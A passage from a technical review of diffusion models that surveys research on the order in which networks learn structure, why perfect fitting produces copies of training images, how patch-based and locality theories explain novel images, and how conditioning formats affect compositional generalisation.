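| Block training, single tokens at a matched pace | 82.7% | 44.4% | 57.9% | 7.0% |
| Block training and block generation | 84.2% | 50.4% | 79.1% | 3.7% |

The standard version mostly repeated itself, so the large gains over it are weak evidence about planning. The last two rows are the informative comparison because they use the same training and reveal the same number of tokens at each step. Filling in whole blocks barely changed the final coverage but made the topics appear much earlier. Some of this early advantage may come from the scoring, because Li and colleagues extract topics from unfinished text, and a continuous passage is easier to read than scattered words.

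The results above come from the text model BD3LM. The gains were smaller in two other models, MDLM and SEDD, whose standard versions already produced healthy text. Final topic coverage rose from 62.4% to 66.4% in MDLM and from 61.9% to 62.6% in SEDD. Each figure is an average over two training runs, so the SEDD result could easily be chance. The share of degenerate outputs from BD3LM fell from 22.8% to 10.9% on real story prompts, which have no hidden topic list to check against.

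## Controlled training experiments on what is learned first

Comparing partly trained networks can show the order in which a network learns, which interventions on a finished network can't. In such comparisons on hierarchical data, networks learn local rules before global coherence. This is the reverse of generation, which settles the class before the detail.

Recent image generators still form the overall picture early. *CAST* (2026) used CLIP to compare the denoiser's estimate of the clean image with the text prompt at every step. The match rose steeply and then levelled off about 11% of the way through generation in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 14% in Qwen-Image-2512 and 21% in FLUX.2-dev. By then the estimates showed the main layout. A half-trained model presumably forms the layout just as early but badly, which would explain why its pictures can have convincing textures and no coherent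 object.

### Learning a grammar level by level

In *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*, Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on tree-structured strings from the Random Hierarchy Model. The network was a U-Net with one shrinking and one enlarging block for each level of the tree. The noise replaced symbols with random ones. They ended training when the error on held-out strings stopped falling, because a network this large can memorise its examples if trained long enough.

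Each trained model then generated 1,024 strings. Because the experimenters know the rules, a program can check every level separately. In the small grammar described earlier, for example, the string 1212 obeys the level 1 rules because it consists of two legal pairs, each standing for part A, but it breaks the level 2 rules because no class produces AA.

Models trained on few strings generated strings that satisfied only the lowest-level rules, and learning each higher level took more data. With small training sets, only nearby symbols in the generated strings were correlated. The correlations extended over longer distances as the training set grew, and at about 100,000 strings they matched the theoretical prediction at all distances. The models learned the levels in the same order when every training update used fresh strings, so the order does not depend on reusing a limited dataset.

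### Why higher rules need more examples

The training data contain only visible symbols, so the network has to discover the hidden ones. Favero and colleagues argue that it does this by grouping strings that occur in similar contexts, much as the program word2vec groups words.

In the small grammar, the pairs 12 and 43 both stand for A. When either comes first, the second pair is 31, 24, 11 or 34. The pairs 42 and 23 both stand for D, and when either comes first, the second pair is 31, 24, 42 or 23. A program that only counted which pairs occur together could therefore group 12 with 43, and 42 with 23, without being given the rules. In a taller tree, it could then replace each pair with its group and repeat this one level up.

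Grouping symbols makes the denoiser's task much smaller. Suppose noise has corrupted only the first symbol of a 16-symbol string, generated by a tree in which every symbol has two children. The other 15 symbols contain all the evidence about it, but four values summarise that evidence: the neighbouring symbol, and the hidden symbols above the next two, the next four and the last eight.

The number of examples needed depends on whether the differences between contexts stand out from chance. Take one visible symbol and one string of $s$ symbols elsewhere in the example. There are $v$ possible symbols and $vm$ legal strings, so any particular combination has a probability of about $1/(v^2m)$. Its frequency in $P$ examples fluctuates by roughly the square root of this probability divided by $P$:

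$$\text{noise} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{v^2 m P}}$$

The signal is the difference between the true probability of the combination and the value it would have if symbol and string were independent. If the two have their lowest common ancestor at level 2, its typical size is about $1/\sqrt{v^3m^4}$, which Cagnetta and Wyart had calculated in earlier work. Each further level divides it by $\sqrt{m}$. About $m$ rules can produce a given visible symbol in a given position, so the symbol's correlation with a distant string is an average over about $m$ possible parents. The parents' correlations have random signs, and averaging $m$ of them shrinks the result by $\sqrt{m}$. At level $\ell$,

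$$\text{signal} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{v^3 m^{\ell+2}}}$$

Setting the signal equal to the noise gives

$$P \approx v\,m^{\ell+1}$$

At level $\ell$, the strings in this calculation consist of hidden symbols from two levels below. The network can detect the correlation with this many examples only if it has already grouped the lower levels, so it learns the levels in order. The formula does not apply to level 1, which has no structure underneath. There the network has to memorise the $vm$ legal strings, which takes about $vm$ examples.

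For $m = 4$, $s = 2$ and $L = 4$, the factor $m^{L+1}$ is 1,024, while each class can produce $4^{15}$ (about a billion) distinct strings. The table also uses a vocabulary of $v = 16$.

| Level | Symbols per block | Estimated examples needed | Distinct legal blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 | 4 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 8 | 4,096 | 262,144 |
| 4 | 16 | 16,384 | 17 billion |

The estimates leave out constant factors, so only their growth is meaningful. At the first two levels, they equal the number of legal blocks, so grouping doesn't reduce the data needed. It starts to help at level 3, and at level 4 the network needs about one example for every million possible strings. Doubling the string length multiplies the data requirement by only 4. In general, the requirement grows as a power of the length, while the number of possible strings grows exponentially.

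### Testing the explanation

For two-level trees, Favero and colleagues measured the training-set size at which half of the generated strings obeyed the top-level rules, and found that it grew as $m^3$, as predicted. A simple program that measures correlations and groups strings by them needed a number of examples that also grew as $m^3$, and as the predicted $m^4$ on three-level trees. When the program used all the symbols in the first group instead of only the first symbol, it needed about as many examples as the U-Net.

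They also replaced parts of the input with synonyms (strings from the same hidden symbol) and measured how much the U-Net's internal activations changed. As the training set grew, activations in the deeper layers of the downsampling half stopped changing in response to synonyms, first low-level ones and then higher-level ones. The network began to follow the rules of a level at about the point where it became insensitive to synonyms one level below.

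These results support the grouping explanation, but the derivation covers only denoising at very low noise and assumes that the network learns a rule as soon as the relevant correlation is detectable. The U-Net's blocks also match the branching of the tree exactly, which probably makes the levels easier to find.

Garnier-Brun and colleagues found the same order in transformers, which have no built-in tree. They compared the networks with exact denoisers that ignored correlations above a certain level. During training, each network first most closely matched the denoisers limited to short-range correlations, then those that included longer-range ones. With 5,000 training sequences, the best match was a denoiser that lacked the top two of the four levels. With 12,000, it lacked only the top one, and with 70,000 the network approached the full denoiser. The networks moved from level to level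 gradually, especially with adaptive optimisers such as Adam.

### Text and photographs

Real text has no known list of rules, so Favero and colleagues measured how far its coherence extends. They trained MD4, a masked diffusion model with about 165 million parameters, on one pass through OpenWebText, a collection of web pages containing roughly $10^{10}$ tokens. They then generated about a million tokens from each copy of the model saved during training.

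After $10^8$ tokens, the model produced strings such as "In popular spokesman typeted in diversity adventure allow price". After $10^9$, it could write "Just like you are growing fast and growing strong", but neighbouring sentences had little to do with each other. After $10^{10}$, one passage stayed grammatical for several clauses but moved from a winter walk to a football match against Juventus.

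Measurements agree with these samples. Until about 70 million training tokens, the correlations between generated tokens were no larger than sampling noise. After that, they extended over increasing distances. In a second test, the language model LLaMA-2-7B predicted each generated token from the text before it. More context improved its predictions only up to a certain length, which grew as the generating model was trained further.

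The text results are good evidence that local coherence comes first, but weaker evidence for a tree. Short phrases recur much more often than long passages, so a network that simply learned frequent patterns first would behave similarly. The essay *Position* (2026) raises the possibility that simplicity biases in general are biases towards patterns that occur disproportionately often, and that these patterns happen to be simple. The predicted growth with $m$ in the artificial data is a more specific test of the grouping explanation.

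Favero and colleagues trained a U-Net with about 120 million parameters on ImageNet photographs at 64 × 64 pixels. Early in training, its samples contained only textures. Broad regions of colour and vague structures came next. After 10,000 updates, when the network had seen each image about once, the samples contained object-like shapes and parts that did not fit together. After ten passes through the data, it generated realistic scenes.

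They compared 10,000 images from each saved copy of the model with real ones, using activations from the layers of a ResNet-18 classifier. The measure, maximum mean discrepancy, is zero when two sets of activations have the same distribution. It reached its final value first in the early layers, then in the deeper ones in order. This matches the prediction, though the measure may favour that order. Each deep layer computes its activations from earlier ones, so errors in texture can also raise the discrepancy in the deep layers. The sequence of sample pictures doesn't depend on a classifier, but it gives only a visual impression.

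### High-variance patterns first

A different theory predicts that large-scale patterns come first in training as well. Wang and Pehlevan (2025), in *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics*, study linear denoisers, which multiply the noisy image by a matrix of weights. As in the frequency account, the image splits into principal components, each of which the denoiser shrinks separately. For a component with variance $\lambda$ and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the error in the weights after training time $\tau$ is proportional to

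$$e^{-2\eta\tau(\sigma^2+\lambda)}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. A larger variance produces a larger gradient and therefore faster learning. The difference between components appears mainly at low noise. If two components have variances of 1 and 0.01, learning is about twice as fast for the larger one at $\sigma^2 = 1$ and about 50 times as fast at $\sigma^2 = 0.01$.

Wang and Pehlevan found that, with all noise levels combined, the training time needed to generate a component with the right variance $\lambda$ is roughly proportional to $1/\lambda$. A component with a tenth of the variance takes about ten times as long. In photographs the high-variance components are mostly broad patterns, so a network that stops training early would be worst at fine detail. Wang and Pehlevan suggest this may explain familiar errors in finger joints and letter strokes.

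They tested the law on fully connected networks, in which every pixel feeds into every unit. With Gaussian data, the training time grew as $1/\lambda$ to a power between 1.05 and 1.13. On 32 × 32 pixel photographs of faces, contours appeared early and details late, but training time depended less strongly on variance. The power was 0.48 for the 57 components whose variance had to grow during training and 0.35 for the 2,914 whose variance had to shrink. A component with a hundredth of the variance therefore takes about nine times as long in the first group and five times as long in the second, rather than 100 times as long.

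Early samples from a convolutional U-Net trained on the same faces showed small coherent patches instead of facial contours. All the components whose variance had to grow did so together, so the order by variance essentially disappeared. Wang and Pehlevan attribute this to the small filters, each of which affects many frequencies at once, so the network can't learn them one at a time. Narrow networks with only 4 channels learned slowly and showed a clearer order by variance, while wide ones with 128 channels learned all the components almost at once.

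### How both orders can hold

Wang and Pehlevan's theory ranks patterns by variance, which depends only on correlations between pairs of pixels, whereas the theory of Favero and colleagues ranks rules about which combinations of symbols are allowed. A network can therefore learn broad gradients of light early and still attach a dog's head to the wrong body.

Both theories also predict that a model learns the strongest statistical signal first. In photographs, the broadest waves have the most power. In the Random Hierarchy Model, the correlations between symbols are strongest within small groups and weaken with each level of the tree. The theories differ in what limits learning. Wang and Pehlevan assume unlimited data and calculate how fast the weights change, while Favero and colleagues calculate how many examples are needed to detect a correlation.

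In *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026) tested whether diffusion models learn pair correlations before more complex structure. They trained a U-Net on greyscale CIFAR-10 images and tested it on both real images and artificial ones drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance. For about the first 1,000 updates, the network denoised both kinds equally well, so it was using only the average image and the correlations between pairs of pixels. After that, it did better on real images. The same sequence occurred with CelebA faces.

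Their theory uses data with $d$ dimensions. The data have extra variance along one direction, and ordinary variance but a non-Gaussian shape along another. A simple denoiser needs a number of examples roughly proportional to $d$ to find the high-variance direction, but at least about $d^3$ to find the non-Gaussian one. For $d = 1{,}000$, that is about a thousand examples versus at least a billion, ignoring constant factors. If the hidden variables behind the two directions are correlated, a number proportional to $d$ is enough for both, so learning simple structure can help the network learn more complex structure.

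The results suggest that convolutional image models first learn pair correlations, at broad and fine scales almost together, then the combinations that make up local features, and last the rules that join features into objects. A fully connected network instead learns pair correlations from broad to fine scales. None of these studies followed the whole sequence in a single network.

Early local learning has sources other than convolution. Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026), in *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, built a denoiser that needs no training. For each pixel, it uses only a patch of the noisy image and outputs an average over the training images, weighted by how well each one matches that patch. They compared it with U-Nets with attention and with diffusion transformers, both of which can combine information from the whole image.

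Early in training, the patch denoiser predicted the individual images that these networks generated from given noise. Across four datasets, the agreement peaked at an $r^2$ of about 0.9 after 10 to 30 passes through the data and then slowly declined. The decline would be expected if the networks began to use longer-range rules, but memorising training images could also cause it. The best patches are large at high noise and shrink as the noise falls, so a network that has learned only local structure can still generate large shapes before details.

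Classes can also differ in how soon a network learns them. Nicoletti (2026), in *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics*, calculated the order for a simplified network trained on Gaussian clusters. The network learned classes with higher variance first, but a large enough difference in the number of examples per class could reverse the order. A single training time for "class identity" may therefore hide large differences between classes.

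### Concepts that combine suddenly

Earlier experiments tested when a network learns to combine properties that appeared only separately in its training data. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) describes diffusion models trained on pictures of circles and triangles that were red or blue and large or small. The training set covered only some of the eight combinations, and each picture's label specified its shape, colour and size. The researchers then had the models generate the missing combinations and used classifiers to check the images.

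The model learned the combinations in order of how many properties separated them from the nearest training example. Rough shapes and sizes appeared by the fourth pass through the data. Blue objects one property away from the training set appeared around the 20th pass, and small blue triangles, two properties away, appeared suddenly around the 40th.

Okawa and colleagues attribute the suddenness to multiplication. A picture counts as correct only if shape, colour and size are all right, so its score is the product of three accuracies. If each skill has probability $p$ of being learned at every step, the chance of having all $n$ skills after $t$ steps is

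$$\big(1-(1-p)^t\big)^n$$

With $p = 0.1$, the chance of having one particular skill is 41% after 5 steps, 65% after 10 and 88% after 20. The chance of having all three is 7%, 28% and 68%. The combined score stays low for longer and then rises faster, although each skill improves smoothly.

In their experiment, multiplying the three accuracies was only part of the cause. Their average rose more smoothly than their product, but the model also learned to change colour much later than shape or size. Even with perfect scores for shape and size, the product would have stayed low until the model learned to change colour.

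In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) varied how much each property changes the picture, a quantity they call concept signal. A stronger contrast between red and blue made the network learn colour faster, and a larger difference in size made it learn size faster. When they asked for a combination of properties that was not in the training data, the model produced images close to a training class early in training, then turned fairly abruptly towards the correct combination.

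They also found that the network had the ability before it could reliably use it in response to ordinary prompts. Around update 8,000, some of the five training runs drew the requested small blue circle almost perfectly, while others still failed. But when the experimenters adjusted the network's internal activations or exaggerated the colour in the prompt, all five runs succeeded from about update 6,000. So part of the delay came from learning to connect the prompt to a skill the network already had.

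The result was similar for faces. The network did not learn to draw women with hats on request within two million updates, but changing its activations made it draw them. Park and colleagues note that most of their evidence comes from simple artificial pictures, while real concepts are often hierarchical or relational.

Yang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization*, explain the order with a simpler task, in which a network learns to copy its input. The training points form $s$ clusters, one for each concept, each lying along its own axis. If cluster $p$ is at distance $\mu_p$ from the origin and has spread $\sigma_p$ along its axis, the strength of the learning signal along that axis is

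$$\sigma_p^2 + \frac{\mu_p^2}{s}$$

A concept's signal is the average squared value of the data along its axis, which plays the same role as variance in the theory of Wang and Pehlevan. With two clusters at distances 1 and 2 and a spread of 0.05, the signals are 0.50 and 2.00, so the network learns the more distant concept first. More varied examples of the weaker concept can reverse the order.

Yang and colleagues found that in networks with more than one layer, the output for an unseen combination can first move towards the correct answer, then swing towards the training cluster with the strongest signal, and later return. They observed a similar rise and fall in accuracy in a diffusion model that generated pictures from text labels. A sudden improvement late in training can therefore be partly a recovery of an ability the model had begun to show earlier.

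## What the layered picture says about generalising and recombining features

The networks in the training experiments eventually generated combinations of shape, colour and size that were not in their training images. A denoiser that fits its training set perfectly can only reproduce that set, so an explanation of new images has to show how real networks fall short of a perfect fit and why the shortfall is useful.

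### Why a perfect fit produces copies

Training minimises the average error over a finite set of $n$ images. The function with the lowest possible error has an explicit formula:

$$D(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(x)\,x_i, \qquad w_i(x) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x - \sqrt{a}\,x_i\rVert^2}{2(1-a)}\right)$$

This is the ideal denoiser described earlier, with the training images $x_i$ as the only possible clean images. As the noise falls, the weights concentrate on a few of them. During this collapse stage, an image that gains a little weight pulls the sample towards itself, which raises the image's weight further, until the sample lands on it.

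Biroli and colleagues calculated when it begins. For high-dimensional Gaussian clusters with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, their formula gives a signal-to-noise ratio of

$$r = \frac{n^{2/d} - 1}{\sigma^2}$$

where $d$ is the number of values per image. They also give a criterion for any kind of data. It can be restated as follows: collapse begins when the noisy image contains just enough information about the original to pick one image out of $n$. For 50,000 images that is about 16 bits, which is very little for a picture.

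Adding training data delays collapse only slightly. For 32 × 32 colour images ($d = 3{,}072$) and $\sigma^2 = 1$, collapse begins at a ratio of 0.0045 with a thousand training images, 0.0090 with a million and 0.0136 with a billion. Delaying it until the ratio reaches 1 would take about $10^{462}$ images. Photographs have much less variance than this in most directions, so their collapse comes at lower noise, but the number of images needed still grows exponentially with the dimension.

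Biroli and colleagues tested the criterion on networks trained with only 200 photographs from LSUN or 2,000 from ImageNet, because a network can't represent the jagged exact score of a larger set. In their copying test, they now checked whether both copies ended on the same training image, and they also recorded when a sample's nearest training image last changed. Both estimates of the collapse time agreed well with the criterion.

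No real dataset is large enough to prevent collapse by itself, so new images must come from networks that do not fit the training data perfectly.

### Three ways for an image to be new

A generated image can be a new sample of a familiar kind, such as a leopard photograph that matches no training photograph. It can be a new combination of familiar attributes, such as a blue triangle from a model trained on red triangles and blue circles. It could also have an attribute that no training image has, such as a new colour. Evidence that a model can do one of these is not evidence that it can do the others.

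*Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (Marion and Wu, 2026) adds a second distinction, between novelty and fidelity. A useful model needs both, because a model that outputs pure noise has perfect novelty but no fidelity, and one that copies its training images has high fidelity but no novelty.

The usual measures don't distinguish making new images from copying. Marion and Wu trained U-Nets on small subsets of CIFAR-10 and calculated the FID of the generated images against the training images and against held-out ones. The two scores stayed almost identical even as a network went from making new images to copying. The training and held-out images come from the same source, so a set of copies is about equally close to both. A good FID score, including those in the earlier sections, is therefore weak evidence that a model can generate anything new.

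Preventing collapse can also harm fidelity. Biroli and colleagues point out that a smoothed score might be inaccurate at high noise as well, where each sample's class is determined. The classes could then appear in the wrong proportions even if each image looks realistic.

### Memorisation arrives late in training

One reason networks don't copy their training images is that training stops before they start to. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained U-Nets with about 4 million parameters on sets of between 128 and 32,768 greyscale 32 × 32 pictures of faces. They counted a generated face as memorised if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

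The FID reached its best value after about 100,000 updates, regardless of the size of the training set. Memorisation began after about $300n$ updates, where $n$ is the number of training images. With 1,000 images that is 300,000 updates, so the network generates good faces without copying for about 200,000 updates. With about 330 images, memorisation begins just as the FID reaches its best value. If the same rate held for a million images, memorisation would begin after about 300 million updates.

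Repetition alone does not seem to explain when memorisation begins. With a fixed batch size, each image had appeared about equally often by the time memorisation began, whatever the size of the training set. But when every update used the whole set, so that each image appeared once per update, larger sets still delayed memorisation in proportion to their size.

Bonnaire and colleagues attribute the delay to the shape of the perfect-fit score. At low noise, this score consists of a smooth part, close to the score of the true distribution, and a jagged part that depends on the particular training images. Networks learn smooth functions first. In a simplified network that can be solved exactly, they found that the time needed to learn the jagged part grows with $n$. Above a dataset size that depends on the network, the network can't represent the jagged part and never memorises.

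Marion and Wu argue that early stopping and this linear growth have "largely resolved" the question of why large models don't memorise. In their experiments, with 2,048 to 16,384 images and 3 to 201 million parameters, larger datasets delayed memorisation and improved the best fidelity. Larger networks also improved the best fidelity but memorised sooner. Their conclusion seems right for typical outputs. However, Bonnaire and colleagues cite evidence that Stable Diffusion and DALL·E reproduce a non-negligible part of their training data, so a long average delay does not protect every image.

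The delay also doesn't explain what a network learns in the meantime. Marion and Wu found that the distance between generated and real images fell, rose and fell again during training, although the training loss was already low. To test whether this happened because networks learn to remove heavy noise, and so learn overall structure, before light noise, they split the loss by noise level, but found no meaningful pattern. They did not determine the cause, and did not see the same rise in similar experiments on ImageNet.

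### Separate training sets, nearly the same denoiser

A network that doesn't copy its training images could still depend heavily on which ones it saw. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* by training pairs of U-Nets on two sets of face photographs with no image in common, then starting both networks from the same noise.

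With up to 100 images per set, each network reproduced its own training images. With 1,000, the outputs resembled distorted training images. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly identical faces that no longer resembled either network's training images. The result was similar for bedroom photographs.

This is strong evidence that networks can generate new samples of familiar kinds. One hundred thousand images is tiny compared with the $10^{462}$ above, so the network and its training must favour a narrow range of functions. But the agreement doesn't show that the shared function is correct, since two networks of the same design could make the same mistakes. Kadkhodaie and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the visual quality of the faces as indirect evidence. Both training sets also came from one collection of faces, so the experiment didn't test any unfamiliar combination.

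To see what the networks favour, they examined how small changes to a noisy image alter the output. At any given image, the denoiser behaves as if it scales each of a set of wave-like patterns by its own factor, as in the frequency account. However, the patterns differ between images because they follow the contours of each picture and fill its uniform regions. The networks used such patterns even on artificial images for which other patterns would have been better, so part of the preference comes from the network rather than the data.

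### Mosaics of training patches

A more specific theory, from *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024), predicts individual images. It starts from two properties of convolutional networks. Locality means that each output pixel depends only on a window of nearby input pixels, and translation symmetry means that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount.

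They then derive the best possible denoiser with these properties. For a pixel $q$ with window $\Omega_q$, it is

$$D(x)_q = \sum_{p} w_p\, p_{\text{centre}}, \qquad w_p \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_{\Omega_q} - \sqrt{a}\,p\rVert^2}{2(1-a)}\right)$$

where the sum covers every patch $p$ of that size in every training image, at every position. This is the perfect-fit formula with patches in place of whole images, so collapse happens patch by patch, and distant parts of a picture can end on patches from different training images. Without translation symmetry, a pixel can use only patches from its own position. With translation symmetry but no locality, the model can only generate shifted copies of its training images.

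Kamb and Ganguli illustrate this with a training set of two images, one all black and one all white, and a window of 3 × 3 pixels. Each pixel of a finished sample is black or white and must match the majority colour in its window. On a 32 × 32 grid whose edges wrap around, vertical stripes alone, each at least two pixels wide, give about 4.9 million allowed images, whereas a perfect-fit model could generate only the two training images.

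To test the theory, they measured the window size in trained networks at each noise level, put these sizes into the formula, and ran the formula and the networks from the same starting noise. Across four small-image datasets and two kinds of convolutional network, the median $r^2$ between the predicted and actual images ranged from 0.89 to 0.96. The formula also reproduced the networks' errors, such as trousers with three legs and shirts with three arms.

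In the theory, these errors arise because the windows, which are large at high noise, shrink to less than about five pixels in the last third of generation. The sampler then draws two sides of a garment almost independently, and neither window shows how many sleeves the other side has.

Windows near the edge of an image also contain information about their position, because convolutional networks usually fill the area outside the image with zeros. When Kamb and Ganguli removed this cue by joining opposite edges, networks trained on handwritten digits produced images that looked more like textures than digits.

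Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, independently built denoisers from local patches. These denoisers also imitated trained networks, with lower error than earlier methods.

The shrinking windows connect the theory to coarse-to-fine generation. While the windows are large, the broad layout has to resemble the blurred layout of some training image, but once they are small, details can come from anywhere in the training set. For small pictures of single objects, this suggests that recombination mostly puts new arrangements of detail on familiar layouts.

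*Efficient and Training-Free Single-Image Diffusion Models* (Qiu, Kutulakos and Lindell, 2026) describes a program that needs no training and denoises each patch by comparing it with the patches of a single photograph. Working at one scale, without a coarse stage, the program produced new images with convincing local structure but lost the photograph's overall layout. When it first generated a small version and used it to guide the larger ones, the layout returned, and the results were as good as or better than those of networks trained for hours on the same photograph. The new images therefore vary locally, but their layout depends on structure already present in the coarse patches.

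The theory fits networks with attention less well. For a U-Net with attention trained on CIFAR-10, the patch formula predicted 100 samples with a median $r^2$ of 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the perfect-fit formula. Kamb and Ganguli observe that the network often seems to cut a coherent object out of the predicted mosaic. Hunt and colleagues found that networks with attention match a patch denoiser best early in training. Zhang and colleagues report that truncating attention in a large model spoils the image most at about the noise levels where the class is settled. Local patches therefore explain much of the detail but not the coherence of whole objects.

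The patch formula also can't generate new attributes. Kamb and Ganguli prove that every pixel of a finished sample has exactly the colour of the centre of some training patch. A network that follows the formula can only rearrange colours and textures from its training images.

### Does locality come from the network or the data?

Kamb and Ganguli attribute locality to the design of convolutional networks. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues disagree in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (2025). They point out that transformers also generate new images although nothing in their design makes them local, and that most U-Nets can use the entire image.

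They explain this with the Wiener filter from the frequency account. Its multipliers determine how strongly each output pixel responds to each input pixel. In varied photographs the main components are broad waves, and a filter that keeps only waves above a certain length responds mostly to pixels within about that length. In the earlier example of a 256 × 256 image, the half-way wave is about 40 pixels long at a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.085 and about 4 pixels long at 10. The windows therefore shrink as the noise falls, even though the filter has no built-in window.

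Lukoianov and colleagues compared these predicted patterns with those of trained networks. On CIFAR-10, both sets of patterns were local. On a dataset of centred faces, the networks' responses followed the correlations between pixels, so one eye affected the other. In the most direct test, they made imperceptible changes to the training images, and the networks trained on them showed whatever non-local pattern the researchers had chosen.

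They also used the filter to explain why networks don't return a training image at low noise. At that noise level, noisy versions of an unseen picture lie far from anything in the training set, so the training objective hardly constrains the network's output there. The perfect-fit formula returns the nearest training image, but a trained network acts much like the filter, removing the noise and keeping the components that stand out from it.

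The filter alone predicted the outputs of trained networks better than the earlier patch-based formulas, even though it does not represent classes or objects. A close match between predicted and actual pixels therefore mostly reflects broad patches of colour and does not show that a theory has captured the objects. The best predictions came from putting the filter's patterns into Kamb and Ganguli's formula in place of the measured windows.

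In the abstract of the revised version, Lukoianov and colleagues conclude that the architecture's main role is to capture locality already in the data. The edited training images show that the data can determine the pattern, but several results suggest that the network also matters. The networks that Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained tended to use contour-following waves even where these were not the best choice. In Kamb and Ganguli's experiments on faces, a U-Net learned to use each pixel's position. A ResNet whose window covered at most 17 × 17 pixels of the 32 × 32 image could not, and its faces were less structured. Convolutional and fully connected networks also learned the same faces in different orders. The data probably determine which pattern is useful, and the network limits how closely and quickly it can approach that pattern.

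### More objects than the training images contain

The experiments so far used models with no prompt or only a class label. In *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, Bradley (2025) studies when a model that takes detailed instructions can follow a combination it has never seen. Bradley trained models on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple coloured objects, and specified where the objects should appear. The training scenes contained a few objects, and Bradley then asked the models to generate scenes with more objects.

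The models all used the same kind of U-Net but received the object locations in different formats. One format is a grid over the image that gives the number of objects in each cell. A second uses the same grid but marks only one randomly chosen object, even if the scene contains several. A third is a ten-slot list of coordinates in random order. The table gives the largest number of locations up to which each model placed all the objects correctly in at least some samples. A classifier judged 1,024 samples per setting.

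| Format of the locations | Trained on 1 object | Trained on 1–3 | Trained on 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, all objects marked | 1 | 7 | 10 |
| Grid, one object marked | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| List of coordinates | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Grid, one object marked, local network | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| List of coordinates, local network | not tested | 9 | not tested |

After training on scenes of one to three objects, the model given the full grid could place seven, while the model given a list of coordinates could not place more than three. The ability to generate new combinations can therefore depend on the format of the instructions, even when the data and network are the same. This is probably because each grid cell is at the same place as the object it describes, whereas a network given a list has to translate coordinates into places.

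Bradley explains the difference with a condition on the score. Suppose that an image divides into separate regions $M_j$, and that each instruction $c_j$ affects only its own region. The probability of the image is then a product:

$$p(x \mid c_1, \dots, c_k) = p(x_{\text{rest}}) \prod_{j=1}^{k} p(x_{M_j} \mid c_j)$$

The logarithm of a product is a sum, and the score is the gradient of that sum. Only one term depends on a given pixel in region $M_j$, so the score at that pixel depends only on the pixels in that region and on the instruction $c_j$. Bradley calls this a local conditional score and proves that, conversely, any score with this property must come from a product of independent regions. Adding independent noise to each pixel keeps the regions independent, so the result applies at every noise level.

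This explains how a model can place more objects in an image than any of its training images contained. The calculation for a single pixel does not include the number of objects, so a pixel near one instruction is calculated the same way whether the scene contains two other objects or eight.

Real scenes don't divide perfectly into independent regions, for example because objects cast shadows on each other. Bradley shows that if the regions are nearly independent, a local conditional score is nearly right, and that the error shrinks as the noise grows. Generation could therefore determine the number and placement of objects at high noise, where independence is a good approximation, and their interactions at lower noise.

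Measurements of the trained models fit this account. In the model that succeeded, the score near a location at high noise depended on that location's instruction and few others. In the two that failed, it depended on distant instructions or on none. At low noise, all the models denoised from nearby pixels and made little use of the instructions. Across a wider set of models, saved at different stages of training, those that used instructions more locally also generalised to more objects.

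The last two rows of the table show a test of the suspected cause. Bradley rebuilt the failing models so that each pixel could use only nearby pixels and instructions, and kept the training data and format the same. With training scenes of one to three objects, the limit rose from 2 to 9 for the single-object grid and from 3 to 9 for the list. After the same change, a model trained only on single objects could place five. This is the best evidence in this section for a mechanism behind new combinations, because changing the suspected cause restored the ability. However, the test covers only one simple kind of scene, and the limit only requires a model to succeed sometimes.

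In CLEVR, networks that use only local parts of the image at high noise can produce new layouts, because the scenes contain several nearly independent objects. In CIFAR-10, where each picture has one centred subject, networks use the whole image at high noise, so patch mosaics mostly vary the details.

### Large text-to-image models

Bradley also prompted Stable Diffusion XL for a dog on the left, a horse in the middle and a cat on the right. To measure each word's influence, Bradley replaced it with padding and recorded how the score changed at different pixels. Each word had nearly the same influence everywhere in the image, so "dog" did not mainly affect the left side. The model rarely placed all three animals correctly. This is a failure of binding, in which a model has the right parts but gives them the wrong locations or properties.

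Some combinations, such as a cat in watercolour, can't be divided into regions because the style affects every pixel. Bradley suggests that the separation might be among the network's internal activations instead, with some responding only to style and others only to content. If so, the changes that two unrelated words cause in the activations should be at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.

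For 24 single concepts in Stable Diffusion XL, such as animals, foods and art styles, similarity was 0.27 to 0.33 between categories and 0.41 to 0.47 within them. Bradley takes this gap as evidence of partial separation, but the evidence is weak because the similarity between categories is well above 0. The ratio of within-category to between-category similarity was 1.4 to 1.6 inside the network and 1.42 when calculated from pixels.

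The training data of Stable Diffusion XL are secret, so nobody outside the company can tell which combinations are new to it. Bradley therefore repeated the analysis on a model trained on a known collection of Flickr photographs. That model drew a cow jumping over a candlestick, a combination absent from its training set, but one example doesn't show how often it succeeds with new combinations.

### From shared features to new combinations

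The forward-backward experiments support the claim that low-level features survive noise that erases the class, as when the leopard became a spotted butterfly. This doesn't imply that the model handles those features separately from the class, or that it can attach them to other classes, including in pairings absent from its training data.

A denoiser that had perfectly memorised its training set could produce this result without handling features separately. Given a leopard under heavy noise, it would return whichever training images best matched the remaining colours and spots, and one of these could be a spotted butterfly. The measurements on ImageNet compared each restored image with its original. Comparing it with the nearest training images as well would show whether the model had generated a new butterfly or reproduced one from its training set.

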